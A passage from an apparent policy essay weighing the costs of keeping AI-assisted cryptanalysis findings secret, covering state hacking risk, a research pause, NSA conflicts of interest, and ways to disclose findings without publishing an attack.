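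But secrecy works only if the companies can keep the secret and nobody else finds the same thing. Constantin cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The HAWK attack supports his argument because it cost about $100,000, which any government and many criminal groups could afford once they had a comparable model.

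A pause may also use up time that defenders need. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause used up roughly two thirds of the lead in this kind of research. The loss may be smaller, because the companies presumably kept improving their models in other ways and could resume from a stronger position. The loss would be greatest if the paused work included checking whether the replacement algorithms are sound, which the lattice result made urgent.

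The people who could do that checking may also be excluded from it. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and some cryptographers from other countries feared that the government would classify their own work and forbid them to read it. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both large companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. The independent experts have less to gain from avoiding regulation than the companies do.

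The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It both protects American systems and breaks other countries' codes, and a weakness in widely used encryption helps it break codes only until everyone has repaired it. An agency that sees every discovery first could be tempted to delay a warning. There is no sign that the NSA did so in December, when it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. But outsiders would not know if it had kept quiet about another finding.

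For most organizations, the missing details make planning harder. A hospital or a small bank cannot replace all of its encryption at once, and it would make different choices if it knew whether RSA or elliptic curves were in more danger, and whether a break was two years away or ten. The NSA sensibly advises organizations to list every use of cryptography, assess the risk and start with the most urgent, but assessing the risk is very hard without that information.

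The government could reveal some of what it knows without publishing an attack. Independent cryptographers with clearances could examine the findings and state how much computing power a break would take, much as outsiders did for the lattice result. A company can also prove it has a faster way to factor numbers, without revealing the method, by publishing the factors of a large number that someone else chose. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Such a demonstration would encourage rivals somewhat, but they already knew from the 2 December warning that there was something to find.
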